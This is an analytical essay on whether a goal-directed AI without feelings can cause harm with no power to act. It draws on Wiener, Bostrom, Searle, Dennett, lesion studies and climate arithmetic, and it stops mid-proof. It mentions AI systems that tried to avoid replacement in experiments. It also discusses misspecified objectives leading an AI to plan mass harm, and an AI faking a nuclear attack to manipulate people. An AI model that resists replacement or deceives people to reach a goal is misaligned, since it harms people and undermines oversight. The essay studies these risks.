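# Can a goal-directed AI without feelings cause harm if nobody gives it power to act?

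## What does the question ask?

In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), people often distinguish between machines that advise and machines that decide. Those who do tend to accept that an AI system could come up with a terrible plan, but hold that the plan is harmless until somebody gives the system the means to carry it out. Guillaume Thierry, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Bangor University in Wales, presented a version of this position to general readers in *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea*, published in The Conversation on 31 July 2023.

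The chatbot ChatGPT had come out the year before, and some experts and industry leaders were warning of human extinction. Thierry wrote that he had been relaxed about AI for years because he had always thought of it as a guide or adviser, but the prospect of systems that take decisions themselves unsettled him. He objected that AI has no emotions and cannot have any, since emotions are bound up with biological senses and instincts. People need emotion to decide well, he argued, because it lets them gauge how much suffering an otherwise rational decision would cause. He described a system without "emotion, empathy and a moral compass" as "the perfect psychopath".

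Thierry then supposed that somebody gives a powerful AI the job of ending the climate crisis and the means to carry out its own decisions. He suggested that it might begin by drastically cutting the number of people alive, since fewer people would cause less pollution and the system would have no human aversion to causing harm. He said that AI could in theory kill large numbers of humans, but that this "depends in large part on humans deciding to give it executive control". Several of his examples of handing over control are quite ordinary. He compared a program that suggests remedies for a company's accounts with one that recovers the debts and makes the bank transfers itself, and a program that reads an X-ray with one that also prescribes the drugs.

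The question is whether a goal-directed AI without feelings can cause harm even if nobody gives it power to act. Thierry comes close to concluding that it cannot, but does not quite say so. Harm here means harm of any size, from a ruined business or a wrong prescription to mass death.

### Feelings, ethics and goals

The phrase about emotion, empathy and a moral compass combines several properties, and the climate example adds a goal. An AI could have some of these without the others, and the argument looks different when we consider them separately.

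Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel like something, such as pain or pleasure. Having ethics here means that considerations of right and wrong, above all harm to others, affect what a person or system does. A newborn baby is sentient but has little or no ethics in this sense. Knowing the rules is not enough, since a swindler can know the law on fraud and still break it. Feelings may not be necessary either. A program that matches donated kidneys to patients can follow rules about need and fairness without feeling anything for the patients. Anyone trying to predict whether the program will do harm needs to know whether the rules govern its output, but doesn't need to settle whether the ethics belong to the program or to the committee that wrote the rules.

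A system is goal-directed when it selects its outputs because they lead to some outcome. A chess program picks moves that lead towards checkmate, though hardly anyone thinks it feels a desire to win. A car-park barrier that rises whenever a car rolls over a sensor is not goal-directed, because it reacts without comparing results.

People find it hard to separate having a goal from feeling a want, because in people the two so often occur together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, gave an example of a goal without a felt want. It appears in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to part of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. When someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", it doesn't feel as though you wanted anything. But you still steered towards a result, because you turned your head, read a watch you had bought for the purpose, and gave one true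 answer out of all the things you might have said.

So the climate example needs a system with a goal and without ethics. Feelings come into it only if ethics cannot exist without them, which is a further claim and a disputed one. (Philosophers call a neighbouring claim, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, the orthogonality thesis.)

### From an objective to an effect

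Whatever goes on inside a system, it can cause harm only through a series of steps. The first is an objective, the quantity or condition that people built, trained or told the system to bring about. The second is a plan, a course of action that would serve the objective. The system then produces an output, which may be a paragraph, a number or a signal to a motor. The output affects the world only when someone or something carries it out. In the climate example, the objective is a stable climate, the plan is to reduce the number of people, and the output might be a few lines of text. Someone or something would still have to do the killing.

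"No power to act" is a claim about that fourth link, and the mildest of Thierry's examples helps show how much harm this condition can and cannot prevent. Chatbots can already guide a homeowner through building a conservatory. Thierry imagined a later system that would manage the job, choosing contractors and paying them from the owner's budget. Suppose the owner asks for the cheapest design that can be up by Easter, and that design has a roof beam too light to bear heavy snow. If the system controls the budget, it orders the beam and pays the builder, and the roof collapses the following January.

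Without the budget, the system can only describe what to build. If the owner is a structural engineer, or shows the drawing to one, the engineer will notice the problem with the beam and reject the plan. But people who ask a chatbot how to build a conservatory mostly ask because they can't size a beam themselves. Such an owner buys the beam, follows the steps and ends up with the same unsafe roof. The system has no more power in this case than in the engineer's. The difference is whether someone who can check the plan sees it before it is built.

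Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine much longer chains of this kind, which end in extinction or in a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They hold that a machine need not be conscious or hostile to cause a catastrophe. They also hold that predicting catastrophe requires a separate argument for each link, because evidence for one does not automatically support the rest. Reassurance requires similar care, since blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, but judging the total risk requires looking for other paths. Their analysis is conceptual and they assign no probability to any of these outcomes, so it is useful here mainly as a method.

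People worried about the first link, the objective, long before chatbots. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also considered a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of national survival. In a warning that people still quote, Wiener wrote that before starting such a machine, its users should make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

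People who quote Wiener's line usually leave out its condition, which is that we cannot efficiently interfere with the machine once it has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for us to gather the information we would need. He compared the human operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signals about where his limbs are. Similarly, the factory owner had every right to halt the production line but didn't know that he should. A person can therefore keep the power to stop a machine and still be unable to use it in time.

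Wiener also rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. Checkers programs of his day could beat the men who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. His worry extended to machines that only answer questions. In a passage from 1964 that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, he imagined people leaving decisions to "an inexorable machine of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

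### Oracles, tools and agents

Bostrom's book sorts possible advanced AIs into four types, and writers on AI risk still use much of the vocabulary. *Superintelligence 15* describes three of them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives, so an AI that did an ordinary office job without supervision would qualify. "Agent" is not one of Bostrom's four types, but people now use the word for much of what he called genies and sovereigns. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, usually through software tools.

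Bostrom's remaining type, the tool, is a system without goal-directed behaviour. One machine can be both a tool and an oracle, which causes some confusion, because "oracle" describes how a system affects the world and "tool" describes how it works inside. A pocket calculator is both, and as an oracle it is superhuman at arithmetic. Bostrom also allowed for an oracle that is a rational agent but can act only through its answers. Both kinds of oracle take questions and return answers, but the calculator's answer depends only on the sum, whereas the agent might choose between possible answers according to what the reader would do next. A goal-directed AI that nobody has given power to act is an oracle of this second kind.

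The guide suggests two scales for describing such an AI, goal-directedness and oversight. Oversight is the degree to which humans have a continuing say in what the AI does. Broadly, the two are substitutes, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. Saying that a system has no power to act places it high on oversight but does not specify its goals.

Bostrom thought a genie looked more dangerous than an oracle, but he also thought the ranking of the types was less obvious than it seems. This is partly because someone with bad intentions can misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended. The types can also more or less imitate one another. For example, someone who has an oracle's blueprints built without reading them has something very close to a genie.

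### Authority and access

"Power" also has two meanings here, authority and access. Authority is permission for a system's output to take effect, which may come from the law, an organisation or a user. Access is what the system can technically reach or change, with or without permission. Thierry's phrase "executive control" covers both, and they occur together in his examples, but a system can have one without the other.

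In his X-ray case, a hospital could authorise an AI to prescribe without connecting it to the pharmacy, so its prescriptions would sit in a file until a clerk sent them on. Or the hospital could connect an AI to the patient records to read the scans, through an account that also happens to allow changes to the drug charts. This second AI could prescribe even though nobody had authorised it to.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, makes a similar distinction in passing. It lists the interfaces through which AI interacts with the world as one factor in its future effects, and legal and regulatory constraints as another. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish what a system can do from what it has permission to do, and they treat limits on access and layers of authorisation as separate safeguards.

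The phrase "if nobody gives it power to act" can be read in two ways. On the looser reading, nobody has authorized the system to act, but it may still have plenty of access, and the question is whether it would use that access. On the stricter reading, nobody has given it access either, and its only output is its answers.

Even an answer can count as an action. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", which implies that answering is a way of acting. Some text takes effect when a computer processes it. An instruction to pay £500 into an account is only a remark in a chat window, but it becomes a payment when it reaches a bank's software. Similarly, somebody who runs a chatbot's code without reading it turns the chatbot's text into action. Other text takes effect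 because people believe it, as when a false cry of "fire" empties a theatre. And when a system has chosen its words for what they will bring about, the words are a step in a plan, just as calling out moves over the telephone is part of playing chess.

Advice can help cause a harm even when the person who follows it chooses freely, as when a con artist persuades a victim to sign a cheque. One could object that the deed then belongs to the person who made the choice. That may well be right about blame, but it matters less when tracing causes.

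Thierry's article ends with a hypothetical case of this kind, in which an AI fakes an attack on a country with nuclear weapons and humans launch a retaliation. Nobody has to give the AI control of any missiles for this to happen, but the AI does need a way to get a false report to the officers on duty, and they have to believe it.

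## Does the danger depend on whether a machine has feelings?

Some writers hold that a machine without feelings cannot threaten anyone because it cannot want anything. Others, including Thierry, hold that such a machine is dangerous because it lacks feelings. Others still think that feelings make little difference. If the first group is right, the climate example fails whether or not anyone gives the machine power to act, since a machine with no wants will not set out to do anything.

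### No desires, no threat

The philosopher John Searle argued that the danger depends on whether a machine is conscious in "What Your Computer Can't Know", his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books of 9 October 2014. He distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from facts that depend on an observer. A banknote's weight doesn't depend on what people think, but the note is money only because people treat it as money. Searle thought that human consciousness is real in the first sense, and that computation exists only in the second. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, a short summary of the review, gives his example of a computer that adds 2 and 2 and displays a 4 that means nothing until a person interprets it.

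Searle argued that if we fear a malicious superintelligence will destroy us, its malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real". The quotation appears in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. Searle even denied that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of the board or of anything else.

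Searle did not think machines were harmless. He found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they recognised. Levine, in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, takes him to be putting computers alongside fires and nuclear reactors, which are dangerous when we misuse them. So on Searle's account the harm comes from what some person does with the machine. That sits badly with harm that nobody intends, such as the bankruptcy of Wiener's bottle manufacturer. MIRI's own example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012, when defective code made millions of automated trading decisions. The code had no malice in it, and the programmers certainly didn't want the losses. (Knight had connected the code to the market, so the case is no help with systems that have no power to act.)

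*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) quotes a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose you analyse a program and find that running it will destroy the human race. Somebody then tells you that running it will also create a conscious machine. Russell says this should not change your prediction, since you already know what the program will do. But because the thought experiment assumes the program's effects, it doesn't show whether an unconscious program could ever be capable enough to have them. Searle might have said that it couldn't. His treatment of Deep Blue makes that hard to maintain, though, because Deep Blue beat Kasparov regardless of how we describe what it was doing.

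In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (September 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun reached a similarly reassuring conclusion without relying on consciousness. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence, like horns, is an adaptation that doesn't itself produce that drive. Female Asian elephants, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Zador and LeCun added that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

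This is a good argument against the machine in the *Terminator* films. It is weaker against the climate example, in which the machine has no urge to rule anybody and is pursuing a goal that people set. The evolutionary premise also fits newer systems less well. Zador and LeCun were writing before companies built assistants out of language models, which learn by imitating enormous amounts of human text. Natural selection shaped the people who wrote that text, though not the models themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, said in a World Economic Forum podcast that such training may pass on human drives, including the wish not to die. He offered this as one possible reason why some systems have tried to avoid being replaced in experiments. Another possible reason is that a system has to keep running to finish almost any task, so it could resist replacement without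 any inherited drive.

When the interviewer asked Bengio whether such behaviour meant that the machines were conscious, he said he didn't think "you need to invoke consciousness", a concept that nobody knows how to validate scientifically. In his view, it is enough to understand that the systems have goals. Searle would have objected to the word "goals", so it needs some defence.

### Goals without experience

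The standard defence comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Dennett described three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. You could trace the electricity through its circuits, which is accurate but far too slow to be practical. You could read its program and assume the machine works as designed. Or you could treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and ask what such a player would do. He called this last method the intentional stance. It is often the only practical way to predict a strong program, and it requires no view about what the program experiences. Dennett went further and held that having beliefs and desires is just being a system whose behaviour this method reliably predicts.

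Many philosophers reject that further claim, but the argument about danger doesn't depend on it. MIRI uses "goal" as shorthand for the outcomes that a system's choices tend to bring about, and is willing to drop the word if anyone objects. It gives the example of a life-size chess board on which you are one of the pieces and Deep Blue moves a robotic knight that can crush you. You would care much more about which outcomes the computer promotes, and how good it is at promoting them, than about whether it meets somebody's definition of a chess player.

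A more serious problem with the intentional stance is that it applies too easily. We can say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, or even that a dropped stone wants to reach the floor. If everything has goals in this sense, then saying that an AI has them doesn't convey much. Researchers have therefore tried to turn the idea into a quantity. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes that the system picks at random. The other assumes that it favours options that score well on some goal, with a dial for how strongly it favours them. Their measure is the improvement in prediction with the dial at its best setting. For a single choice among n options, it comes to

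score = max over β of the average of [ log p(choice) − log(1/n) ], where p(choice) is proportional to exp(β × value of the choice)

If a mouse reaches a fork with cheese on the left, its goal-directedness score is 1 bit if it always goes left, about 0.19 bits if it goes left three times in four, and zero if it goes left half the time (using base-2 logarithms). The calculation does not use the mouse's feelings about cheese. It does depend on which goal we test for, so a low score may only mean that we guessed the wrong goal.

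In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it is given. They first tested each ability separately on small subtasks. They used the results to estimate how well the model should do on a larger task that required all of the abilities, then compared that estimate with its actual performance. Models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly did worse than estimated. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts urging the model to try harder made only a moderate difference. So the models were goal-directed to some degree, and this was distinct from their ability. But these were models from early 2025, and the companies have since released far more capable agents. The test also covers only goals that a user states, so it doesn't show whether a model pursues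 any others.

### Can any goal go with any intelligence?

The claim that feelings don't matter is related to the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) claimed that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have "more or less any" final goal, meaning a goal it seeks for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi for ever. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning.

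The phrase "more or less" in Bostrom's thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. Bostrom added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects human beings, might not be easy in practice. The thesis implies that being clever enough to manage the climate would not by itself make a machine care about people, but it is not a prediction about which goals real systems are likely to have.

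Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal, not the goal itself, which is very nearly Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They find this comforting because it means we get to choose the goal, but Bostrom worries that we may choose badly or fail to install the goal we chose.

Some philosophers have objected to Bostrom's thesis because they think moral knowledge motivates action. On this view, anyone who fully understands that cruelty is wrong will feel some pull against it, and a superintelligence would understand this better than we do. David Hume's theory that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would answer the objection, but Bostrom pointed out that he didn't need it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely good at planning without ever forming those beliefs, or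 be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires.

A related objection draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. If it is, we might expect a sufficiently intelligent being to notice the mistake and drop the preference, and perhaps to drop a preference for covering the world in paperclips too. Bostrom was willing to grant that the man is irrational, but argued that he can still plan flawlessly around his odd preference, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom held that we need to know about this kind of skill to predict what a system will do.

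One might object that this makes the thesis true almost by definition. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, presents the thesis in a way that invites this objection: if intelligence is only sophisticated means-end reasoning, of course it doesn't guarantee benevolence. I think the objection is fair as far as the logic goes.

 

The substance of the thesis is the further engineering claim that this narrow kind of intelligence is enough to have large effects on the world.

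The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, responding to Russell in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), wrote that current discussion of superhuman AI suffers from flawed intuitions about intelligence. In a later paper, *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that human intelligence looks like a tightly integrated system, which includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it is not at all clear that these parts can be separated. If they can't, it would be impossible to build a highly intelligent machine that misses the point of a request.

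Current language models don't settle this. They handle a very wide range of tasks, and nobody has shown that they feel anything, but they learned from human writing, so they are not a clear example of intelligence without human emotion and culture. Mitchell's argument is also less reassuring because humans, whose intelligence is integrated with emotions and common sense, still built nuclear weapons.

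VanRullen also separates intelligence from consciousness. He argues that the risk of extinction rises with intelligence and, to a first approximation, doesn't change with consciousness. If a fairy's wand made an existing AI conscious without changing its abilities, he thinks we would have a conscious entity with roughly the intelligence of a mouse, and no reason to expect doomsday. Many people would rate today's systems well above a mouse, but the reasoning still holds because the wand wouldn't change a more capable system's abilities either.

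He allows that some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, may depend on whatever produces consciousness, a possibility he calls conscious supremacy. Companies that wanted those abilities would then end up building conscious machines, knowingly or not, and the most dangerous systems would all be conscious. This is about as much of Searle's position as anyone can defend. It would limit how capable unconscious machines could become, but they could still be capable enough to do serious harm, for example by recommending a roof beam that is too light.

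### Machines as sociopaths

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks we should want machines to be conscious. In a 2017 paper that VanRullen quotes, he called consciousness the root of empathy and wrote that without it "our computers are sociopaths". After ChatGPT came out, he wrote an essay for the Wall Street Journal in which, according to Futurism, he argued that consciousness evolved as part of what equips us to be social, and that a sociopathic machine able to make consequential decisions would be "powerfully dangerous".

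He argues that a being has to be conscious to understand other beings as conscious and share what they feel, and that without this empathy it will lack the restraint that keeps most people from hurting each other. VanRullen accepts something like the first claim but notes that consciousness isn't enough for empathy, which may also need a humanlike body or an ability to model other minds. He reports that at least two companies now say they want to promote artificial consciousness to reduce existential risk.

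Making AI conscious could backfire. VanRullen points out that the main threats to humanity's survival so far have come from humans, who are conscious and can empathise. He also says a conscious AI might turn on people because they had mistreated it, a motive that a machine without feelings could not have. There is also no accepted test for whether an AI is conscious. Graziano suggested checking whether the computer can tell a human from another computer, but a program might learn to do that from patterns in the text.

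We can compare the second step, from missing feeling to missing restraint, with evidence from people who have lost some of their emotional responses through brain damage.

### What brain damage does to decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio had earlier made a well-known scientific case for Thierry's claim that people need emotion to decide well. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. They did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but their lives fell apart. When Damasio asked one of them to choose between two dates for his next appointment, the man spent almost half an hour considering his other engagements, the likely weather and anything else that might affect the choice. Damasio finally suggested one of the dates, and the man said that was fine.

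Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, we feel it in the body, and the brain stores the connection. When a similar option comes up, a trace of that bodily state returns and steers us away before we have worked through the consequences. Without these markers, every option looks equally worth considering. Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game in which two of the four decks pay well but lose money in the long run. Healthy players moved away from those decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for one. Patients with ventromedial damage showed no such response and kept choosing the losing decks. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) later found that healthy players often know which decks are bad earlier than Damasio's group had supposed. The sweating may therefore result from what players know rather than guide their choices.

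These patients are an odd model for the machine in the climate example, which is supposed to be ruthlessly effective. Damasio's patients were mostly ineffective, and the person they harmed most was often themselves. If emotion were necessary for every kind of good decision, we would expect an emotionless machine to be bad at reaching its goals. But Deep Blue chose its chess moves very well without emotion. Damasio's hypothesis describes how human brains narrow down many options, which machines can do by other means.

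A better test of Graziano's second step came from Michael Koenigs and colleagues, including Damasio, in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They gave moral dilemmas to six patients with ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. In the hardest dilemmas, participants judged whether it would be right to do something horrible to one person to save several, such as pushing a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five others. The patients with ventromedial damage approved of such acts more often than either comparison group.

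The groups answered alike on other kinds of dilemma. The patients, like everyone else, rejected hurting another person at close quarters for selfish reasons, as in a story about a teenager who considers killing her unwanted newborn.

Other research broadly fits this pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results for people with frontal head injuries and people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes, and reports that patients with ventromedial damage sweat less than others when they consider such dilemmas. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found the same tendency in 20 people with alcohol dependence compared with 20 healthy people. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological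 Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with hippocampal damage approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did and were more emotionally aroused during the task. Some studies also found no increase in utilitarian answers, according to *Moral reasoning, moral decision‐making, and empathy in Korsakoff’s syndrome*, although they did find that people gave less developed reasons for their decisions.

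So in humans, an emotional aversion to hurting someone probably helps prevent harm. But weak emotion is only one way to reach the utilitarian answer. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* describes another, in which a person feels the aversion but overrides it by reasoning, and people with greater working memory are more likely to give utilitarian answers. We can't tell from the answer alone whether someone felt little aversion or overrode it.

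These patients also differ greatly from a machine that proposes killing people to lower emissions. They were answering questions about imaginary situations, and there are no reports that any of them acted on their answers. More importantly, they had lost some of their aversion to causing harm but still cared how many people were harmed. A patient who would sacrifice one stranger to save five wants fewer deaths, whereas in the climate example deaths don't count against the plan at all.

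### Feeling harm and weighing it

Saying that a machine lacks empathy may mean that it has no information about harm to others, that it has the information but doesn't act on it, or that it acts on it without feeling anything. Software that plans radiotherapy calculates how much radiation each arrangement of beams would deliver to a tumour and to the nearby spinal cord. It can then reject any arrangement that exceeds a limit for the spinal cord. The software has information about the harm and acts on it, presumably without feeling anything. If somebody deletes the limit, the software will still calculate the dose to the spinal cord correctly, but it may recommend a plan that paralyses the patient.

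That deletion describes the sociopathic machine better than any missing emotion does. A person can also feel bad about harm to others without weighing it when deciding what to do, as when a driver feels sick at the sight of an accident and doesn't stop.

Graziano and Thierry still have a point about how many kinds of harm human feeling can prevent. The radiotherapy software protects the spinal cord because somebody thought to include it. A civil servant whose minister tells her to cut emissions doesn't need to be told not to commit mass murder. The idea would horrify her if it occurred to her at all, as would countless other plans that nobody had thought to forbid. Any substitute for empathy would have to rule out a similarly wide range of plans.

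Nobody has shown that only felt emotion can do this. Language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about harm, and they can often recognise a harm that no one listed for them. But recognising a harm, like calculating the dose, is not enough. The model must also give the harm enough weight to change its answer, and we can find out whether it does by examining its answers, without first settling whether it is conscious.

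## Why might a system told to fix the climate propose something drastic?

A system that gives no weight to harm may still recommend something harmless, if that happens to be the best way to reach its objective. The climate example adds the claim that the best way to fix the climate is harmful. Stuart Russell told a version of it before Thierry did, on BBC Radio 4 when his book *Human Compatible* was new, and Wells quotes the interview in *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity’s downfall?* Russell imagined a very intelligent climate control system whose users want carbon dioxide back at preindustrial levels. The system works out that "the easiest way is to get rid of all the human beings". If the users forbid it to kill anyone, he went on, it might convince people to have fewer children instead, until eventually there were no humans left. The system would need no means of killing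 for this second plan, as long as people listened to it.

In his 2023 post *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio gives the example of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and designs a virus that decimates the population, because its instructions weren't clear about what counted as harm and because humans are the main obstacle to the goal. He claims only that an AI could do catastrophic harm if it were smarter than all humans, acted autonomously, and had goals that didn't strictly include human well-being. He accepts that people may learn to design better systems, but replies that nobody has yet worked out how, and that a large difference in power between the AI and humans could amplify a slight mismatch in goals. He compares this to how society wants companies to provide useful goods without causing harm, but tells them to maximise profit within the law, and more powerful companies tend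 to find more loopholes.

*Nine Things You Should Know About AI* recounts another version from Russell, in which nobody plans any deaths. Delegates to COP36, a future climate conference, ask an AI to help with ocean acidification. They know that narrow objectives are dangerous and try to allow for this. The AI finds a chemical reaction that solves the problem but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

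These stories illustrate the claim that the instruction "fix the climate" does not rule out terrible plans. We can check that claim with some arithmetic, but the stories are not evidence about how a real system would behave.

### Four ways to reach zero

Climate researchers often break emissions down with the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × emissions per unit of energy

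Rounded figures for 2024, based on data from the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and the Global Carbon Project, give

8.2 billion people × $13,600 × 5.8 megajoules per dollar × 58 grams of CO₂ per megajoule ≈ 37.5 billion tonnes of CO₂

The identity lists the factors a plan can change. It is true by definition, since the income and energy terms cancel out, so it doesn't explain why emissions are high.

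Suppose that a system's only objective is to make the left-hand side as small as possible. A product is zero when any of its factors is zero, so four very different worlds would fully meet the objective: one with no people, one where people have no income, one that somehow produces its goods without energy, and one whose energy emits no carbon. Halving the population would cut emissions to just under 19 billion tonnes, but so would halving the carbon emitted per unit of energy, and the objective gives the system no reason to prefer the second.

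Even without a preference for drastic plans, the system may rank them above gradual plans that reach the same goal, because they work faster. Replacing the world's power stations, vehicles, furnaces and boilers takes decades, and a steady decline to zero over thirty years would still add about 560 billion tonnes of CO₂ to the atmosphere. If the objective counts total emissions over time, a plan that works in a month scores much better than one that takes thirty years.

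Each rule we add, such as one against killing, shifts the best plan towards harming something else that nobody thought to value. If killing is forbidden, population can fall only through fewer births, which is slow, so income becomes the better target. Global emissions fell by about 5% in 2020, when governments closed much of the economy because of COVID-19. A system that minimises emissions would close much more of it and never reopen it. If we also forbid any fall in income, only the last two factors remain. Ordinary climate policy works on these too, but the system still gives no weight to anything outside the formula. It might flood inhabited valleys for hydroelectric power. It might also cut down forests and burn the wood in power stations, because the formula covers only emissions from energy, and national accounts normally record the carbon from wood as a loss of forest instead.

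The answer changes when the objective is people's welfare and climate damage counts as one of the things that reduce it. Killing people or making them poor would then lose far more welfare than it could save. The best plan is to keep spending on clean energy until another dollar spent there prevents less harm than it would elsewhere, which is roughly what most economists mean by good climate policy. Making and moving things will always take some energy, so emissions per unit of energy is the only factor that can reach zero while people are alive and not destitute. A civil servant told to cut emissions starts with that factor because she already values people's lives and prosperity.

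The definition of welfare still needs care. If the objective is average welfare, for instance, the score goes up when the least happy people die.

### Would the drastic plan work?

The thought experiment also assumes that getting rid of people would fix the climate, which is only partly true. In *Is there warming in the pipeline?*, MacDougall and colleagues (2020) ran a set of climate models in which CO₂ emissions suddenly stop. Fifty years later, the average temperature change across the models was less than a tenth of a degree. So if humanity disappeared tomorrow, warming would roughly stop, but the planet would stay about as warm as it is now for centuries.

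Whether exterminating people would achieve the objective depends on how the objective is worded. It would work if the objective were to end emissions. But the users of Russell's system want to restore the preindustrial carbon dioxide concentration of about 280 parts per million, and the air now contains about 425. The oceans and plants would absorb part of the excess, but some of it would remain for thousands of years. Even if the system killed everyone, it would still need machinery to remove the rest from the air.

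Killing only some people, or limiting births, is much less effective. Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Human population reduction is not a quick fix for environmental problems*, projected that even a rapid worldwide move to a one-child policy would leave the population in 2100 similar to that of 2014. In another of their projections, a catastrophe killed 2 billion people over five years in the middle of the century, and there were still around 8.5 billion people in 2100. According to the University of Adelaide's *Reducing population is no environmental 'quick fix'* (2014), the two ecologists concluded that policies on consumption and recycling would bring more immediate gains. O'Sullivan (2015), in *Population stabilization potential and its benefits underestimated*, replied that they had understated what lower birth rates could achieve. But even on her view, lower birth rates take decades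 to have much effect. Many countries with high emissions per person also have few births already, so there are fewer births to prevent in the places where each one adds most to emissions.

A system that understood demography would probably reject a one-child policy because it would take too long to work. The same reasoning would lead the system to favour a cruel plan if it were quick and effective.

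### Variables that nobody mentioned

The climate example is one case of a more general claim about optimisation that Russell (2014) made in *Of myths and moonshine*. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in the world, a system that optimises it will often set the others to extreme values. If we care about one of those, we may hate the result. Russell wrote that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as in the story of King Midas.

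The extreme values arise because most things compete for resources. A builder told only to maximise the number of bedrooms in a house will keep shrinking the kitchen, because every square metre of it could be part of another bedroom. He doesn't dislike kitchens, but his instructions give him no reason to stop before the kitchen is gone.

Russell's "often" leaves room for exceptions. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that his claim is likely to hold when a system pushes some quantity to an unusually high or low value, but less obviously holds when the quantity only has to reach an ordinary one. For example, asking for four bedrooms is safer than asking for as many as possible. But as the title suggests, a modest target can become dangerous again if the system tries to make sure of hitting it exactly. A system that must keep carbon dioxide at 280 parts per million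 with the greatest possible certainty has a reason to remove anything that might disturb the level, including people, who disturb it a great deal.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of the general claim. In its model, a human knows what is good, and a robot changes the world on the human's behalf.

The human cares about a set of attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so not every combination is possible, and no attribute can fall below its minimum. The human can't describe everything, so the objective mentions only some of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise the stated objective until it is as high as the limits allow.

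Their first result is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its floor. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute. That would improve the objective, so the robot hadn't reached the maximum.

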